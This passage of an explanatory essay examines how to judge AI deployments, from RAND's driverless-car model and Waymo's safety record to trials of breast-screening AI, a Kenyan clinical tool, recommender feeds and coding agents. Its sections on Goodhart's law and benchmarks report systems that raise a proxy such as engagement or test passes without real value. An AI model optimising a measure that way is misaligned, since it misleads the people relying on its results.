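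Their model projected American road deaths in 500 scenarios. These varied how quickly people bought the cars, how quickly the cars improved, how much people drove and whether ordinary cars became safer too. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
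| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | By 2035 | Before they go on sale |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the long run, waiting did not save more lives under any of the conditions that Kalra and Groves tried. A much simplified version of the arithmetic shows why:

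lives saved in a year = deaths without the cars × share of miles × reduction in risk

Suppose 40,000 people would otherwise die in crashes each year. Early autonomous cars that are 10% safer and drive 1% of all miles would save 40 of them. Later cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of all miles would save 28,800. Almost all the benefit comes in the later years, so the case for starting early depends on whether it leads to safer, widely used cars sooner.

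Kalra and Groves thought it would, because the cars would learn from driving on real roads. Waiting could do about as well only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which they considered implausible.

Waymo has since come close to doing that. Its taxis have driven less than 0.01% as far as Americans drive in a single year, yet their injury crash rate would already pass a 75% threshold. A strict standard would therefore have done less harm than it does in RAND's model, at least for this company and these cities. But the model counts deaths, and Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to measure its death rate reliably. Waymo also needed public roads to improve its software and collect its evidence.

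The current debate is mostly about how fast to expand driverless car services. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a surgeon who compares driverless cars with a drug that works so well in a trial that researchers stop early and give it to everyone. The comparison is fair for injuries in Waymo's cities, but weaker for deaths and for companies that have not published their mileage. Also, unlike patients in a trial, people who share the road with driverless cars have not agreed to take part.

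### Consent, shifted risk and trust

RAND's reasoning could also justify deploying cars that are more dangerous than human drivers, which RAND did not propose. Suppose the first cars were 10% more dangerous and drove 1% of all miles. They would kill an extra 40 people a year, but deploying them early would save 28,800 lives if it brought the mature fleet forward by a year. A strict consequentialist should accept this trade if the forecast is reliable.

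Menon and Alexander call this approach "long-term risk benefit". They would require a company to justify it explicitly and to use it only to adjust another way of balancing risks. People who might be among the extra 40 have usually not agreed to the trade-off and may not know how the cars make decisions. A forecast of lives saved decades later is also easy to get wrong, and a company that wants to sell cars has an incentive to make it optimistic.

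Early deployment can also shift danger from one group to another. Menon and Alexander imagine a car that has fewer collisions than human drivers but always hits the smaller pedestrian when a crash is unavoidable. Changing Lanes similarly objects that a fleet could meet the average-driver standard even if it drove badly around children, provided it did well enough elsewhere. The British draft deals with this better by ruling out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

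Kalra also saw a danger in deploying too early, because a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry and lead to more deaths than any delay would. She thought the best time to deploy was probably when the cars were somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. General Motors closed its driverless-taxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, 14 months after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Waymo kept expanding, so the damage to the industry was limited.

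In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman expects people to judge the cars by individual crashes rather than by their overall record, asking each time whether they would have avoided the crash themselves. Koopman accepts that this is not the best method on utilitarian grounds. A fleet that prevented a hundred crashes could still lose public support over a single crash that most parents would have anticipated.

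There is some evidence that people expect self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers. The Department for Transport cites a survey by DG Cities, a British consultancy, which found that making the vehicles safer than careful and competent drivers could greatly increase public support, although many respondents didn't treat safety as a priority. In workshops that the department commissioned, people gave moderate support to the careful and competent standard, and liked it more once they understood that it required better driving than the average driver's.

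This evidence is too limited to show how much safer the cars would have to be. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that many San Franciscans already pay more for a Waymo than for a taxi with a driver.

### When extra driving cancels the gain

Comfortable taxis could lead people to travel more, and a lower crash rate per mile can then go with more crashes. Zipper gives the example of cars that are 20% safer than human drivers but increase total driving by 30%:

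0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04

The city would have 4% more crashes. Koopman told Zipper that deaths per person are a better measure than deaths per mile, because they include the effect of extra driving.

For a fleet that shares the road with human drivers, the break-even point depends on how many of its miles replace miles that people would have driven. The rest may be empty, replace a bus ride or belong to a trip that nobody would otherwise have made. If we treat those alternatives as free of crashes, the fleet has to meet these minimums to reduce the total:

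| Fleet's crash rate compared with human drivers | Share of its miles that must replace human driving |
|---|---|
| 20% lower | More than 80% |
| 50% lower | More than 50% |
| 82% lower | More than 18% |

Waymo's taxis in California drive nearly half their miles empty. If the miles with passengers all replaced private car trips, a fleet with an 82% lower injury crash rate per mile would still prevent many injuries, but a fleet with only a 20% lower rate would cause more injuries than the cars it replaced.

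Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving without passengers than Uber and Lyft cars do, which adds tens of thousands of vehicle miles a day. The extra traffic can slow down everyone else. Menon and Alexander add that driverless cars might all choose the same route and jam it, since no single car would gain by taking another.

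Taking passengers from public transport is worse for safety than taking them from their own cars. Streetsblog quotes an estimate by Todd Litman, a transport researcher, that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. Even if a taxi cut the risk of dying in a car by 82%, which nobody has yet shown, someone who switched from the train would face 1.8 times their previous risk. Their trip would also endanger pedestrians in a way that the train did not.

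Extra trips can still be worthwhile. A blind man who takes a taxi to see a friend he could not otherwise visit adds to the miles driven in the city. Crash counts reflect the added risk but not the benefit of the visit.

A rough calculation suggests that such trips are usually worthwhile. At Waymo's rate, a million miles of new trips would cause about 0.67 injury crashes. If each crash seriously injured one person and the average trip was five miles, the harm would come to about 91p a trip at the official British value for a serious injury, or £1.82 if the taxi also drove five miles empty. This leaves out deaths, congestion and pollution, but many people who cannot drive would gain much more than £1.82 from getting out of the house.

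A city should also compare the taxis with other ways to reduce crashes. Zipper recommends speed limiters, narrower traffic lanes, protected cycle lanes and better buses. He says that Helsinki and Oslo, without driverless taxis, have each gone a year with no pedestrian or cyclist deaths. A city can usually make these changes and allow the taxis as well, but Zipper worries that politicians will put off unpopular changes to the streets while they wait for better cars.

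### Danger and disruption without a crash

American drivers have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's taxis have repeatedly driven past buses with their red lights flashing. The company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and said a software update had fixed the problem by mid-November.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether the update worked, because most of the violations came after it. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta recorded six. In one case, a taxi stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, though the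 period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody catches it.

A violation that injures nobody adds nothing to an injury crash rate, but it can still be dangerous. Even if all 25 recorded violations ended without a collision, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of hitting a child in each violation would extend up to 11%.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. NTSB investigators found that six vehicles passed the same stopped bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo was one of the six, according to Land Line, a magazine for truckers. Waymo has said that its taxis are safer around school buses than human drivers, while Koopman thinks they may be about ten times worse. To settle this, researchers would need to know how many stopped school buses each group encountered, since miles driven don't help much.

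Driverless taxis can also cause harm by standing still. Zipper reports that many Waymos froze and blocked major intersections when traffic lights went out during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fault in shared software can block dozens of intersections at once, many more than a single panicked driver could. Streetsblog also mentions taxis obstructing emergency vehicles. If a patient died because an ambulance arrived late, crash records would not link the death to the taxi, so a city would have to log the minutes of delay itself.

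Passengers face other dangers that crash rates don't measure. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that people may be less likely to wear a seat belt in a driverless taxi, which would make crashes more deadly. Passengers in a driverless taxi also can't be assaulted by a driver, but they have no driver to help them if they have a heart attack.

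## Trials and proxy measures in other deployments

To judge driverless taxis, researchers have to build a human benchmark and correct it for busy streets, unreported crashes and empty cars, because nobody randomly assigns trips to human drivers or driverless taxis. In medicine and software, researchers can often run a randomised trial of an AI system. Random assignment makes the groups with and without the system alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so a later difference between them comes from the system or from chance.

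Weaker comparisons don't rule out other explanations. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, added automatic reminders to its medical records. Within a year, its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But Penda was also running other programmes to improve care, so this before-and-after comparison can't show how much the reminders contributed. A benchmark test might show that a program diagnoses written cases better than doctors do, but not whether a busy clinician would read its advice.

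A trial also has to count the right outcome. Researchers often settle for a proxy measure, something easy to count that stands in for the outcome that matters. For a program that advises clinicians, the chain looks like this:

good advice → clinician acts on it → better treatment → patient recovers

Any of the links can fail, so a trial that stops at "better treatment" may not reveal whether patients benefit.

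### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists to spot cancers. A radiologist still read every scan, and a second radiologist read those that scored 10.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes a trial in which screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44% less reading. Detection is an imperfect proxy for benefit, because some tumours grow too slowly ever to harm the woman, and finding them leads only to needless treatment. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that were discovered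 before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's plan allowed AI to raise the rate by up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval is just within that margin. Screening with AI was therefore not much worse by this measure, despite the lighter workload, but the trial did not establish whether it was better.

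Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose more clearly, from 73.8% to 80.5%:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Finding harmless tumours also raises sensitivity. If AI had found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women but left the interval cancer rate at 1.76, sensitivity would still have been 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from extra detection, and its value depends on how many of the extra cancers were dangerous. The expert panel is optimistic because most of them were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Comparing deaths from breast cancer would answer that question but take far longer.

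### Clinical advice in Kenya

Penda's newer tool, AI Consult, uses the language model GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but still makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared nearly 40,000 visits after Penda gave an AI tool to a random half of its clinicians. Doctors rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which had used the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) was a later, larger test of patient outcomes that followed 9,347 patients of 103 clinicians for 14 days.

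| Study | Experts' ratings of the notes | What happened to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool | 3.8% did not feel better after eight days, against 4.3% without it |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan with the tool | Treatment failed for 2.2%, against 2.0% without it |

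Neither difference in patient outcomes is statistically significant. In the second study, treatment failed slightly more often with the tool, but after Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. Their results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

Part of the explanation is that most patients recover anyway. Treatment failed for 94 patients without the tool. Preventing 16% of those failures would have left 79, a difference that chance could easily produce. Clinicians also didn't always take the advice. Experts judged 92% of a sample of red alerts to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20% of them.

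The ratings may also overstate the improvement in care, because the experts saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Better notes are useful, but a patient gains little if the clinician has only described the same treatment more fully.

Even measures that come from patients can mislead. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients presumably wanted antibiotics they didn't need. A clinic that judged its doctors by how many of their patients sought care elsewhere would reward overprescribing.

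### What people click and what they want

A recommender system chooses which posts or videos to show each user, without anyone approving each choice. Companies usually design it to increase engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people want the posts that such a system selects.

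In February 2023, researchers collected two lists of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the ten that the engagement algorithm would have shown first, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Each user rated all the tweets in random order. The study compared the two lists at one moment and did not test the effects of using either feed over time.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But users wanted the tweets it chose only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). They wanted the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75.

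Milli and colleagues then built a feed for each user from the ten tweets across both lists that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan. However, hostility fell almost entirely because the feed removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want is probably a better guide to their satisfaction than counting clicks, but it won't necessarily make public debate less hostile.

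### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. Suppose a video company keeps every change that increases the time people spend on its app. The last column shows how much users value the app, on an invented scale from 0 to 100. The company doesn't know these scores.

| Change to the app | Minutes a day | Value to the user |
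|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 50 |
| Remove spam | 26 | 58 |
| Learn each user's interests | 33 | 66 |
| Play the next video automatically | 39 | 63 |
| Favour videos that make people angry | 46 | 52 |
| Send alerts at night | 50 | 41 |

The first two changes increase viewing by making the app better. Once the company runs out of such improvements, it can still increase viewing by making the app harder to stop using. People end up watching two and a half times as much, even though the app is now worse than the version full of spam.

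An analyst who checked the proxy after the second change would see that minutes and value had risen together, so minutes would look like a safe target. Randomised trials that counted only minutes wouldn't help, because all five changes would increase minutes. The company could find out when to stop by regularly asking a random sample of users whether their time on the app was well spent.

In the Kenyan study, clinicians with AI Consult made 21.5% fewer treatment errors according to the language model GPT-4.1's ratings of their notes, but 12.7% fewer according to doctors' ratings. AI Consult relies on a language model, so clinicians may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly. Korom and colleagues mention Goodhart's law as a possible explanation. This possibility is a good reason to keep some human raters, even though the models' ratings matched the doctors' more often than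 the doctors' ratings matched each other.

### Chatbots and loneliness

Chatbots also act without anyone approving each reply. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025), describes a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

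Participants were slightly less lonely at the end, but the trial can't show that the chatbot was the reason. Every group used one, so the overall change rests only on comparing participants before and after, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use the chatbot and include a group that doesn't use one.

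The random assignment does support comparisons between text and voice. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely than those with text, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and less dependent on the chatbot. But the voices also changed how long people talked, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people with equal use leaves out any effect that a voice has by keeping them talking.

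The text chatbot also gave empathetic replies most often, in 47% of its messages, compared with 29% for the neutral voice. A test that scored only the replies would have ranked the text chatbot first, although its users did worse on loneliness and dependence for the same amount of use.

### Developers' speed

People can also be wrong about whether a machine helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. The AI tools were assistants, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers accepted less than 44% of the code the tools generated.

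| Estimate | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

Measuring productivity by lines of code could have hidden the slowdown and suggested a large gain. On tasks with AI, developers wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected the work to take.

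Those tools are now out of date, and METR started a second trial with newer ones in August 2025. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI.

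Suppose a developer has five tasks that each take 10 hours with or without AI, and five that each take 20 hours by hand but only 2 with AI. Using AI for all ten cuts the total from 150 hours to 60. If the developer submits only the first five tasks, the trial will show no benefit, even if it randomly assigns which tasks are done with AI.

### From passing tests to a usable change

Software agents can now write a whole change to a program on their own, and automatic tests are the easiest way to grade it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, uses such tests to grade fixes for real problems from open-source projects. METR (2026) asked maintainers of such projects to review changes that had passed. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had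 no chance to respond to feedback.

Tests can also be too strict, so a pass rate can understate as well as overstate how many solutions work. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one particular solution, and these tests can fail a different solution that works.

The coding company Cognition built a benchmark to test whether a maintainer would accept an agent's code change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent works alone on each problem, and grading combines hidden tests with criteria that maintainers wrote, including whether the change breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions.

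This is closer to what a software project needs, but it's still a proxy. An accepted change may cause a fault months later, and developers can train models to meet the criteria without making the code easier to maintain.

### Effects that a trial can miss

A trial usually assumes that giving the machine to one person doesn't affect anyone else. Suppose patients compete for a fixed number of clinic appointments, and half of them, chosen at random, get a software agent that grabs every cancelled slot:

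| Who has an agent | Wait with an agent | Wait without one | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 10 days | 10 days |
| Half the patients | 6 days | 14 days | 10 days |
| Everyone | 10 days | – | 10 days |

The trial would find that agents save eight days of waiting, even though they create no appointments and patients with agents gain only what the others lose. If every patient had an agent, the agents would compete with each other and nobody would be seen sooner.

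Effects on non-users can also make a benefit look too small. In the first Kenyan study, a clinician described "a ripple effect on non users of AI", whose notes had improved too. If colleagues learn from each other, the group without the tool gets some of the benefit and the difference between the groups shrinks. Similarly, if a recommender promotes angry posts, people may learn to write more of them, and those posts then also appear in chronological feeds.

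Some effects take longer to appear than a trial lasts. Agweyu and colleagues raise the risk that clinicians who rely on AI Consult for years might lose skills. In the first study, the share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the signals, which suggests that they were learning to avoid mistakes. But that study lasted less than three months, so it can't rule out a loss of skills over years.

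The AI system may also change during the study. Penda adjusted AI Consult's alerts and made it faster in the first month, then began coaching clinicians to use it. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in that month and 13% afterwards. Korom and colleagues see this as evidence that coaching helped, but the improved software and the clinicians' growing experience could also explain some of the difference.

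The average outcome can improve even when some people end up worse off. If a chatbot makes 90 users less lonely by 0.1 points and ten users lonelier by 0.8, the average improves by 0.01. Researchers can look for those ten by comparing subgroups, such as people who were already isolated. But if they test 20 subgroups in which the chatbot has no effect, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant effect at the 5% level is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Fang and colleagues found that people with a stronger tendency towards attachment ended up lonelier, and sensibly treat such findings as ideas for further trials.

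### Designs that help

Researchers can reduce spillovers by randomising whole groups, or clusters, such as towns or clinics. A trial that gave appointment agents to everyone in some towns and nobody in others would correctly find no saving, provided patients booked only in their own town.

The cost is statistical precision, because people in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes. A standard formula gives the loss:

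effective sample = number of people ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of people in a cluster, and ρ (rho) measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians, who had about 91 patients each. If ρ were 0.01, their 9,347 patients would provide as much information as about 4,900 independent ones. Randomising the 16 clinics instead would have stopped colleagues in different groups from sharing ideas at work, but with the same ρ, the patients would have provided only as much information as about 1,400 independent ones.

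A staggered roll-out eventually gives every cluster, such as a clinic, the AI tool, but chooses the starting dates at random. This suits a health service that doesn't want to deny anyone a promising tool. However, most of the data with the tool come from later months, when other things may have improved, which can make the tool look better than it is. Suppose three clinics adopt a useless tool in February, March and April, while errors everywhere fall from 20% in January to 19%, 18% and 17% in the following months. The average error rate is 17.7% for the months with the tool and 19.3% for those without it. Comparing clinics within the same month removes this false benefit. But by April every clinic has the tool, so this comparison is no longer possible, and any effect that takes a year to appear will be hard to detect.

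Following people for longer catches delayed effects, but some will drop out and the software may be obsolete before the results arrive. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its final results in January 2026, by which time there was a newer version of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version in the trial. For interval cancers, the figure hardly changed, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The update might therefore do little to help detect the cancers that screening misses.

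Companies and health services can keep randomising after launch by leaving a small group on the old version for a year or more. This would measure the long-term effects of a product people actually use, but it becomes hard to justify once the new version is clearly safer.
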